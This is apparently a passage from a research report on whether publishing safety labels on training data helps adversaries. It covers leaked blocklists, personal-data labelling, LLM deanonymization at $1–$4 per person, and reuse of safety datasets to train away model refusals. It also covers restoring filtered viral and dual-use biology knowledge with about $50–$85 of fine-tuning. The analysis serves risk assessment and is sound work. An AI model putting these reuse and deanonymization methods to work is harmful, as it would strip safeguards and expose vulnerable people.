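Several governments have kept secret lists of web addresses for internet providers to block, mainly because of child sexual abuse material. Critics of leaks argue that offenders can use such a list as a directory. In 2009 someone leaked a list of about 2,400 addresses said to come from Australia's communications regulator, which disputed that the leaked list matched its own. Asher Moses reported in the *Sydney Morning Herald* that about half of the addresses had nothing to do with child abuse, and that one belonged to a Queensland dentist. In 2010 AK Zensur, a German group that campaigns against blocking, checked 167 addresses on the Danish blocklist and found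 only three that still led to material that could count as child sexual abuse imagery.

That is a precision of 1.8%, so an offender would have had to try about 56 addresses for each find. The group opposed blocking and had a reason to look for errors, but low precision is plausible anyway because illegal sites move or go offline while their old addresses stay on the list. A labelled text corpus doesn't decay like this, because it contains a copy of each document. Both checks measured how accurate the leaked lists were, but neither measured whether anyone had used them to find abuse material, so they don't show how much harm the lists did.

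**Catalogues of software flaws.** Security researchers have better data, because they can count attacks. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) uses records from 11 million Windows computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws that their finders announced in full with flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks.

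Both studies concern information that was new to most attackers. A closer parallel to labels on public text is the catalogue that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has kept since 2021. It lists only security flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and federal civilian agencies must fix them by a deadline. The security company Bitsight reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalogue and 621 days to fix others. Some of that gap may reflect how serious the listed flaws are, and the comparison does not show whether the catalogue also attracts attackers. Still, drawing attention to these known flaws plausibly helps defenders more than attackers, because once a defender installs a fix, attackers can no longer use the flaw against them.

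**Locations of rare species.** Defenders can do much less with these labels. Stuart, Rhodin and colleagues (2006) report in *Scientific Description Can Imperil Species* that after biologists published formal descriptions of a turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti and a gecko from southern China, prices in the pet trade reached $1,500 to $2,000 per animal. Hunters almost wiped out the turtle in the wild, and the gecko disappeared from the place where biologists had first described it. When Yang and Chan described two more Chinese geckos in 2015, they left out the locations for this reason.

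These case reports were chosen because things went badly, so they can't show how often publishing a location leads to poaching. But the mechanism is clear. Collectors already had money and knew how to catch geckos, and they learned what to look for and where from a short scientific paper.

The material in a labelled corpus, like the flaws in the US catalogue, is often already public, which limits what the labels add. But people who might be harmed usually can't install a fix, and the owner can't recall copies that others have downloaded. In this respect a harmful document is more like the gecko. There is most reason to expect harm from labels when people learn from them about material they would not otherwise have known to look for, and least when the labels repeat a list that attackers already have.

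### RAND's test for public maps

US agencies faced a similar decision after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when some of them took maps and infrastructure data off their websites. Baker, Lachman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined this in *Mapping the Risks* (2004). They proposed judging each dataset on three points:

- **Usefulness:** would the data help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
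- **Uniqueness:** could the attacker get the same information elsewhere, for instance from a textbook, a commercial map or a visit to the site?
- **Benefit:** what would the public lose if the agency restricted the data?

The team applied the test to 629 federal datasets. Fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% looked both useful and unique. They found none that were essential to an attacker. These are expert judgements about what attackers need, not observations of attackers, and the team assumed that an attacker could usually choose among many targets and sources.

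Uniqueness is the same as the counterfactual test. For safety labels, usefulness depends on enrichment and on how severe the flagged items are. Uniqueness depends on the cost of relabelling and on what search tools already exist. The removed *Deep Ignorance* documents would probably fail the uniqueness test, because their source corpus and the filter recipe are public. A dataset that experts had spent years labelling for truly dangerous methods might pass, even if every document in it were on the open web.

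For maps, RAND could often show that an attacker had another source for the same fact, such as the location of a power station. Each document in a labelled dataset also has another source, but the set that the labels pick out may not. An owner who checks each document separately will conclude that nothing in the dataset is unique, and will miss the work that went into choosing the documents.

### Classification by compilation

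American secrecy law has a rule for this situation. Under section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship". That association must meet the normal standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

A flagged set could fit the first part of this description, since a reader can see from it that certain scattered documents belong together. It is harder to say whether the set meets the last condition. An expert who read any one of the documents would recognise the danger without the label, so the document arguably reveals it already, but a novice would miss it. Whether the label adds an association therefore depends on who is reading, so the decision again rests on the counterfactual test. Courts have recognised a related interest,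 called "practical obscurity", in personal records that are public but hard to gather.

By 2003, Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, had used public sources to map the fibre-optic cables that connect American businesses. According to Laura Blumenfeld's report in the *Washington Post*, some officials and executives wanted the dissertation kept secret, and a former White House cybersecurity adviser suggested burning it after it was graded. The map added something to its sources, because nobody had combined them this way before. But the fact that one student could make it is also evidence that a capable adversary could.

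Critics object that the same argument can justify withholding almost anything, because any harmless fact might prove dangerous when combined with others, and nobody outside the agency can prove that it won't. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traced how US agencies used this reasoning to refuse requests for records, more aggressively after 2001. He accepts that adversaries can assemble harmless pieces of information into something dangerous, but objects that agencies made claims no one could test and that courts mostly deferred to them. He argues that judges should scrutinise such claims more closely.

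A dataset owner's claim about the risk of releasing labels is more useful if someone else can check it. Nearly any label could help an adversary, so it is much more informative to say that a particular set would save a trained biologist a week, or that rebuilding it would take $8,500 and an engineer who can train a classifier. An outside reviewer can test an estimate like that by trying to rebuild part of the set. If the job takes only an afternoon, the owner no longer has the main argument for keeping the labels secret.

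## Labels on personal data

Labels on personal data vary widely in how much work they save someone who means harm. A programmer can find most of the email addresses in a corpus in an afternoon, but someone has to judge each passage to find everyone the corpus describes as an undocumented immigrant. Every item also concerns a particular person, who may have legal rights over the label as well as the text.

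### Three kinds of personal detail

Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, had twelve law students mark up 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, the students marked what someone would have to mask to hide one named person's identity. Their scheme separates three kinds of detail:

- **Direct identifiers** point to one person on their own, such as a full name, an email address or a phone number.
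- **Quasi-identifiers** are details that outsiders may know and that identify someone only in combination, such as a job, a town or a date.
- **Sensitive attributes**, which TAB calls confidential, could harm a person or expose them to discrimination. TAB takes its five categories from EU law: health, beliefs, politics, sex life or orientation, and ethnic origin.

Here is an invented passage from a letter to an advice charity:

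> Maren Osk (maren.osk@example.org), born in 1979, is a nurse in Tarnwick. Ms Osk moved there in March 2009 and belongs to the Quaker meeting. She is HIV-positive and undocumented.

An annotator using the TAB scheme might mark it like this:

| Words marked | Kind of information | Identifier | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maren Osk | Person | Direct | None |
| maren.osk@example.org | Code | Direct | None |
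| 1979 | Date or time | Quasi | None |
| nurse | Demographic | Quasi | None |
| Tarnwick | Location | Quasi | None |
| Ms Osk | Person (same as Maren Osk) | Direct | None |
| March 2009 | Date or time | Quasi | None |
| Quaker meeting | Organisation | Quasi | Belief |
| HIV-positive | Demographic | No need to mask | Health |
| undocumented | Miscellaneous | No need to mask | None |

The last two rows look odd. TAB bases its masking decision only on whether a detail could identify someone, and strangers rarely know a person's HIV status, so it would not help them identify Osk. "Undocumented" gets no sensitive category because immigration status is not on the EU list. A labeller who copied the scheme unchanged would protect Osk's name but leave exposed the two facts most likely to do her serious harm.

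Direct identifiers, such as names, make up only 4.4% of the labelled tokens in TAB, while quasi-identifiers make up 63%, according to *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023). The students started from suggestions made by software but corrected or added about 24% of the marked items. Each case took them an average of 22 minutes, including checking.

### Linking several details to one person

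Suppose Osk's country has 20 million adults, of whom 200,000 are nurses. If one in every thousand adults lives in Tarnwick, the town has about 200 nurses. About one in fifty of those, or four, would have been born in 1979, and probably only one of them moved to town in March 2009. This arithmetic assumes the details are unrelated, which is never quite true, but it shows why deleting the name is not enough. Pilán and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, date of birth and postcode together single out between 63% and 87% of people in the United States.

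Anyone who reads the letter can do this without labels. The labels make it easier to do at scale because they turn loose text into a table with columns for job, town and date, which a computer can match against a staff directory or a list of professional licences.

An employer or a former partner who already knows Osk could also use the table to learn about her health, by looking up a nurse in Tarnwick born in 1979 and reading the health column. Removing her name would not stop them, because they already know her name and can find her row without it.

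### What labels add for emails, keys and diagnoses

Some personal data has a fixed form, and simple pattern matching finds it. *StarCoder* (2023), a report on a language model for programming by the research collaboration BigCode, compares pattern matching with a detector trained on human labels:

| Item | Patterns: precision | Patterns: recall | Trained detector: precision | Trained detector: recall |
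|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| IP addresses | 71% | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Secret keys | 3.6% | 49% | 62% | 81% |

The labels made emails almost no easier to find. For keys (codes that let one program log in to another's service), someone using patterns would have to check about 28 strings to find each real key, compared with fewer than two using the detector. The test set behind these figures was rich in personal data because BigCode had used pattern matching to choose more than half of the files it sent for labelling. Both methods would probably be less precise on ordinary code.

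Patterns can find email addresses, but they do not separate private ones from the rest. BigCode's annotators marked 10,018 addresses, of which 3,141 were in licence notices, where programmers usually put them on purpose, and 1,407 were placeholders. The other 5,470 looked private. The trained detector distinguished these groups so poorly that the team dropped the distinction. Labelling email addresses as such therefore adds little, and labels for those their owners did not intend to publish were hard to reproduce, at least in 2023.

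Applying a label such as "HIV-positive" or "undocumented" always requires judgement. A search for either term returns news, medical advice and campaign material, and someone has to decide which passages describe a particular living person. The label records that decision. Together, the labels create a new directory of people who have HIV or are undocumented, sortable by town, even if every page in it was already public.

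### Personal data in CommonPool and Common Crawl

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion web images and their captions. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% of it, used software to flag likely personal data, and checked the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. They also found 142 items that gave a person's full name together with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Many of these came from news sites, and some concerned celebrities.

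Their search for résumés offers a rare measurement of how much judgement adds to a keyword search. The researchers used keywords to find 3,634 images that they could download. Only 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not an obvious fake, and the researchers could match 168 of those to a real person's online presence. Someone with only the keywords would therefore open about 22 images to find each confirmed person, instead of one with the researchers' final list. From the 168, the team estimated that the whole dataset holds between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. The true figure is probably higher, because the search was mostly in English and many people have no public profile to match.

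CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by running a face detector and publishing the position of every face it found, so that the download program could blur the faces. But users can turn off the blurring and use the same coordinates to cut out the faces. In practice, the coordinates probably make this only slightly easier, since face detectors are free. The larger failure was that the detector missed many faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images and confirmed by eye that 854 contained human faces even though the first detector had found none in them. That implies 100 to 119 million such images in the full dataset, though most of the missed faces were very small.

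About a fifth of the links no longer worked, but the index still contained the captions and face coordinates. If someone has taken down a photo captioned with a person's name and illness, anyone with the index can still read both.

The best evidence on login credentials comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports that the company Truffle Security scanned the December 2024 archive and found 11,908 keys and passwords that the relevant services still accepted. They appeared on 2.76 million of the 2.67 billion pages, or about one page in a thousand. One key appeared 57,029 times.

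The company used its own open-source scanner and 20 servers. Attackers can test keys automatically too, so labels on keys save them less work than the 3.6% precision of pattern matching suggests. These labels are also unusual because a key's owner can make them harmless by cancelling or replacing the key, which a person can't do with a diagnosis. Leon reports that Truffle Security worked with the most affected services to cancel or replace several thousand keys, after which a list of the old keys no longer gives anyone access.

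### How BigCode and ROOTS handled their own data

BigCode paid crowd workers $39,000 to label personal data in 12,000 short code files, and they found 22,950 items. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), the project gives researchers access to these labels case by case. Applicants for the *PII dataset* ("PII" means personally identifiable information) fill in a form and must agree to use the data only for training or testing software that removes personal data, and never to share it, even in modified form. If a programmer asks BigCode to remove their code from the source collection, the project also removes it from the labelled files.

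BigCode also released both the detector it had trained on the labels and a version of its training corpus with the detected items masked. The original corpus, The Stack, stayed available to anyone who accepted its terms, and users had downloaded it about 50,000 times by May 2023. Anyone who compared the two versions could see much of what the detector had masked. The restriction therefore protects the 12,000 files and their unusually careful labels, but gives little protection to the people whose data is in the wider corpus.

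Dataset owners can also let outsiders inspect a corpus without handing it over. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a search engine for ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus used to train the language model BLOOM. The search engine returns extracts of at most 128 words. The server replaces any personal data it detects with a coloured marker, so readers can see that the text contained personal data without seeing the data itself. Researchers who want the full text have to apply for access.

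The visible marker is itself a label. Where a result also links to its source page, a reader could follow the link and see what the marker hides. This weakness is limited because Piktus and colleagues had source addresses for only some parts of ROOTS, which did not include the part they identified as a major source of personal data. The search tool lets people look up their own names and flag what they find, but it can't verify that a name belongs to the person searching for it. Hong and colleagues raise the same concern about a search tool for LAION-5B.

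### Free detectors and cheap identification

In April 2026, OpenAI published Privacy Filter, a detector that anyone can download from Hugging Face and run on a laptop (OpenAI, 2026). It marks eight kinds of personal data: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports a precision of 94% and a recall of 98% on a benchmark of invented text. Real text is harder, and OpenAI warns in the model card that the detector can miss names from less familiar naming traditions and may perform worse outside English.

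For those eight kinds, published labels now save an adversary very little work. But Privacy Filter has no category for health, beliefs or immigration status. Its makers trained it to find identifiers and often to leave the surrounding context unmasked, so it would mask Osk's name but leave "HIV-positive" in place.

Developers can also retrain it for new categories. In one test, a small amount of extra training data raised its combined score for precision and recall from 54% to 96%. The owner of sensitive-attribute labels therefore has a second reason for caution. The labels list the people in one dataset, and someone could also use them to train a detector that finds similar people in others.

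Large language models can also name a person from a description. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, then gave summaries of the users' comments to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

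The researchers expect most pseudonymous users to be harder to identify than people who link to their LinkedIn profile, since those people aren't trying to hide. They also tested the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists, though nobody could fully verify those matches.

In a larger experiment by Lermen and colleagues, a model summarised the clues in each person's posts, a search compared the summaries and picked likely matches, and a stronger model reasoned about the best candidates. With the system set so that 99% of its answers were right, search alone found 4.4% of the true matches, and adding the reasoning step raised this to 45.1%. Labels on quasi-identifiers would help mainly with the summarising, which a model already does cheaply.

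Labels on sensitive attributes help an attacker choose whom to identify. Suppose a forum has a million anonymous users, of whom 1,000 say that they have HIV. Trying to identify every user, at $1 to $4 each, would cost $1 million to $4 million. A keyword search might narrow the search to 20,000 users, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000. Accurate labels would narrow it to the 1,000, at a cost of $1,000 to $4,000. Cheap identification therefore makes these labels more dangerous, although it makes labels on names and addresses nearly redundant.

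### Practical obscurity and Google Spain

Long before language models, courts had to decide whether gathering public facts can invade someone's privacy. In *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for the Freedom of the Press* (1989), a journalist had asked for the FBI's summary of the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had reportedly won defence contracts with help from a corrupt congressman. Much of the information in such a summary is public in local court and police files, but the US Supreme Court let the FBI refuse. It saw a vast difference between records that someone might find by searching courthouses around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The summary would destroy what the court called the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records.

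The ruling interprets an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so it binds government agencies but not private dataset owners. Its reasoning still fits safety labels closely, because the harm came from compiling the records rather than from any single record.

In Europe the idea does apply to private companies. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices about a forced property sale to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still returned links to them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can require a search engine to drop such links from the results for their name, even if the original page is lawful and stays online. The public's interest can outweigh this right, for instance if the person is a public figure. The court reasoned that a list of results gives anyone a structured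 profile of a person that would otherwise be very difficult or impossible to assemble.

A published table of sensitive labels does much the same, with the most damaging facts already picked out. It is also harder to correct than Google's index because the table's owner can't recall downloaded copies.

Practical obscurity probably still offers some protection to pseudonymous users who write little about themselves, and a label that singles them out would remove part of it. Lermen and colleagues argue that obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users, which might make withholding labels seem pointless. Their results don't fully support that claim, because their agent failed to identify a third of a group that was easier to identify than most, and every attempt cost money.

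### Inferred and pseudonymised data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including information from public web pages. Hong and colleagues contrast this with the privacy laws of California and Oregon, which exempt much "publicly available" information. California does, however, count inferences about a person as personal information. Oregon lists immigration status as sensitive, so "undocumented" could count as sensitive data there but not in the EU.

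A safety label is usually a model's or an annotator's inference, and four rulings of the Court of Justice suggest that this does not put it outside the law:

- In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, so opinions about a person count.
- *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian rule that officials' declarations of interests appear online. A partner's name can reveal sexual orientation by deduction, and the court treated such data as sensitive.
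- In *Meta Platforms* (2023), a case about tracking people's visits to other websites, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

None of these cases concerned training data, so a labeller has to reason by analogy. A classifier's guess that an identifiable writer has HIV would very likely be health data, even at 60% confidence and even if it is wrong. Someone can lose a job because of a false entry in a directory of such guesses.

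The GDPR forbids processing sensitive data unless an exception applies. One exception covers facts that people have clearly made public themselves, which would not include a diagnosis disclosed by a friend. Another allows research with suitable safeguards. Labelling sensitive passages counts as processing even when the purpose is to delete them, and it creates a more revealing record than the original text.

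Replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation) helps less than owners often hope. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that data is personal if someone has a means of identifying the person that they are reasonably likely to use. Methods that need disproportionate time, cost or labour do not count. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) applied this test to comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, which an EU agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which could match the codes to names. For Deloitte, they were personal data only if it could realistically identify the people who wrote them.

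That distinction may help an owner who shares coded data with one trusted laboratory under contract. It helps much less with a public release, because the recipients then include anyone who has a search engine and can pay a few dollars for an AI agent. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release that didn't name a researcher but gave details such as her nationality, her father's workplace and the size of her grant. A journalist worked out who she was, and the court held that the details had made her identifiable. As identification gets cheaper, more coded datasets are likely to fail the *Breyer* test, including some that their owners had good reason to think were safe to publish at the time.

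The safest response for a labeller is to record less. Someone who only wants to clean a corpus can mark Osk's last sentence "mask this" without recording whether it is about health or immigration. Such marks still draw attention to private passages, but someone looking for people with HIV would have to pick out the relevant passages from a much larger number of marked job titles, towns and dates. The labeller can delete the marks once the masking is done and checked. Researchers who study how a corpus portrays people with HIV need the category, but often they need only a count of the passages, not a list of the people.

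## Labelled harmful text as training data for harmful models

Someone can train a model on a flagged dataset without reading any of it. The model may then produce harmful text on request, or answer dangerous questions that it could not answer before.

A flagged set with low precision can be almost useless to a reader but still useful for training. A person who has to open 37 documents to find one severe item may well give up, but a training program processes all 37. The 36 wrongly flagged documents use a little computing time and perhaps weaken the effect of the training.

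### How a label becomes a target

A harm score that can steer a program away from harmful items can also steer it towards them. Suppose a system searches for outputs that maximise U − wH, where U is usefulness, H is the harm score and w is a positive weight. Changing w to a negative number is enough to make the system favour harmful outputs.

Labels that help developers remove harmful documents from training data could also help someone train a model on only those documents. Many safety datasets pair a good answer with a bad one so that a model learns to prefer the good one, and a person could swap the two to teach the opposite preference. A classifier trained on the labels can also score a model's outputs during training, and someone could use those scores to reward harmful outputs. An owner who withholds the flagged documents but releases the classifier has therefore not ruled out this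 kind of misuse.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes a well-known case from drug design, in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals prepared a talk on misuse for an arms-control conference. The company's software normally penalised toxicity when proposing new molecules. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead, and within hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. They wrote that, after decades of using computers to improve health, the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us".

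The team made none of the molecules, so the exercise shows what the software predicted, not what would work as a weapon. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many such agents people already know. That is a fair objection about how much AI adds to what weapon-makers can already do, but the case still matters for labels. The researchers did not need a new collection of harmful examples, because the toxicity predictions meant to protect patients also worked as a target.

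### Safety datasets reused to remove refusals

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. O'Brien and colleagues document how one public safety dataset can serve both purposes. It contains harmful requests, each with a harmless and a harmful answer. The researchers used the pairs of answers to build defences into two small models from Maini and colleagues, then used the harmful answers to train the same models to comply. In their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues similarly tried to teach models dangerous biology using the WMDP papers, which other researchers had collected to help models unlearn it.

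In both cases, researchers were testing their own defences. The experiments show that such reuse is practical, but they do not measure how often people who mean harm do it.

A labelled harmful set may not add much for someone who only wants a less cautious model, because there are other ways to get one. Maini and colleagues gave their models ordinary safety training and then trained them further on school maths problems. After the maths training, attacks on the model that had learned from unfiltered web text succeeded 38.8% of the time, nearly four times as often as before. A set of harmful answers would probably remove refusals more thoroughly.

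### Behaviour and knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects behaviour and knowledge differently. By behaviour they mean tendencies that don't require precise facts, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. Knowledge, such as a detail of laboratory science, is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A fluent model can work out how to be insulting from ordinary language, but it has to have seen a measurement to know it.

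Datasets of flagged toxic posts and datasets of flagged dangerous technical documents may carry different risks. Training on toxic posts would probably change mostly how a model talks, which is easy to change by other means, while training on the technical documents could give it knowledge it lacked.

### Why filtering toxic text has not reliably made models safer

Removing toxic text from the training data makes a model's writing less toxic, at least before any safety training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports an experiment in which filtering out about 9% of a large text collection reduced a combined measure of toxic output by 18%. The model also became about 1% worse at recognising toxicity.

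Maini and colleagues found a larger problem in models with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared several sets of training data by how often attacks succeeded after safety training and the maths problems:

| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Safest documents plus rewritten versions of milder harmful ones | 33.6% |
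| The same plus refusals based on the worst documents | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons based on those refusals | 20.0% |

The researchers conclude that the model trained only on safe text did worse because its training data contained no unsafe patterns, so it had not learned how to respond to them. The filter in the second row removed mildly sensitive text as well as the worst, so the result doesn't show that a narrower filter would have the same effect. The last three rows also show a constructive use for labels: the researchers needed the labels to identify the worst documents and turn them into refusals.

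In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further by deliberately adding toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried to reduce toxicity in several ways, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The toxicity scores below run from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

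| Pretraining data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic before steering but much easier to detoxify. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. Strong steering reduced its toxicity further but noticeably damaged its general language ability. Beyond 10% toxic text, the benefit of adding more shrank.

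Li and colleagues explain this through the geometry of concepts inside a model. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of many dimensions. When it has more concepts than dimensions, some of the directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as:

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept i. An entanglement of 0 means the concept is at right angles to every other concept, so shifting it doesn't change them. An entanglement of 1 means it shares a direction with another concept, so shifting either one also shifts the other.

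To test the idea, the researchers trained a tiny model to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. In the larger models, simple classifiers could also detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model whose training data included 4chan.

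Anyone who downloads the model can turn steering off, because it happens while the model runs, and get the model that scored 49.5. Li and colleagues also tried preference training, which changes the model itself by rewarding better answers. This reduced toxicity to 27.5 for the 10% model and 38.9 for the clean one, but a user may be able to reverse it with more training.

O'Brien and colleagues retested two of the models from Maini and colleagues. The model trained on filtered text was only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and it was much easier to mislead with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. All of these models are small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that large ones would behave the same way. But in these tests, keeping toxic text out of a model's training data gave little protection against someone who wants a toxic model, so withholding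 a dataset flagged as toxic may not give much either.

### Filtering dual-use biology

Filtering worked much better against biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters described earlier. They tested the models on questions about the biological proxy knowledge that the filters targeted, after removing questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they presented each option separately and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on both tests.

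| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering removed 40% to 50% of the model's margin over chance on the first test and almost all of it on the second. The model's average score on four standard tests of general ability hardly changed.

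The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the WMDP papers. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text also broke some of those safeguards but had no such effect on the filtered models.

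Filtering gave weaker protection when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because filtered models could use it. Someone with a finished set of flagged documents might therefore skip training and give a model the relevant ones. None of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with such passages.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training run on 300 million tokens costs about $50 in computing for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

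### Is good training data the bottleneck?

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is not much of an obstacle, because anyone who can run 100 steps of training has the chips, code and skill to run thousands more. They see good data as the likelier bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and the researchers infer from this that a good training set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial expert help.

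If this is right, publishing a flagged set would remove the most expensive step in making a harmful model. But the $200,000 figure is weak evidence of how much that step costs. It covers test questions as well as documents, and cybersecurity as well as biology. The biology documents were published papers from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the makers had to select them but not write them. The cost of selecting them can't be worked out from the total.

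Selecting harmful text is also getting cheaper as AI prices fall. Maini and colleagues trained their safety classifier on only 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, and O'Brien and colleagues used a freely available model to label about 75,000 web documents.

Cheap labels can be inaccurate, however. A stronger model later overturned 97% of the top scores from Maini and colleagues' classifier. Nobody knows how much such errors would hurt a training run, and O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort put into a dangerous dataset and its effect on a model is poorly understood. Cheaper labelling also won't produce a training set if the most important knowledge exists only in experts' heads or in restricted files.

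The bottleneck argument therefore looks weak for material like the WMDP papers, which are public and where a model can do much of the sorting. It is more plausible for subjects where only a few experts can tell a correct document from a wrong one. A dataset's owner can test this on a harmless stand-in topic by comparing a model trained on the expert-labelled set with one trained on the same set relabelled without experts.

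### Viral data in ESM3 and Evo 2

Some biology models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers can filter training data by species, because public databases record which organism a sequence comes from. That record works like a safety label, and anyone can use it to collect the sequences a developer left out.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews two models whose developers excluded viral data from training. ESM3, a model of proteins, was trained without viral proteins and did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and it was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

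Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tried to restore this ability in a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They measured how well the model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order. Further training on viral sequences raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The training took 29 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost about $85 at the November rental price.

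Wei and colleagues also tested the original model without further training, and a simple formula fitted to its internal activity scored up to 0.159. They infer that the model already had the knowledge despite the filter. That may be too strong, because the same method scored about 0.10 on a language model never trained on genetic sequences. Much of the original model's score may have come from the laboratory results used to fit the formula. The researchers call even the best agreement modest and say their findings do not show a real-world threat.

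There is no unfiltered version of Evo 2, so nobody can tell exactly how much the filter reduced its performance. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training matched pairs of protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the same kind of agreement score by 0.124 on viral tests and left non-viral results almost unchanged. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses. The effect grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster as they got bigger.

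Training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, at a computing cost of at most $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but the experiment did not include any. The estimate also leaves out the work of finding the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

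Both studies also tested whether data on related viruses can make up for missing data. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, training Evo 2 on close relatives of a held-back species quickly improved its predictions of that species' sequences. Data on more distant relatives helped much less, and in one of two cases made no significant difference. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing virus families from the training data mainly weakened a model on those families. Withholding data on one species may therefore achieve little if data on its close relatives are public, while withholding data on a whole family could do more.

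### Functional annotation and raw sequence

A raw sequence is a string of letters representing the building blocks of a gene or protein. Functional annotation records what the sequence does, or how changing it alters its function, usually based on laboratory experiments. Much like a written justification for flagging a document, the annotation identifies the part that matters and explains why.

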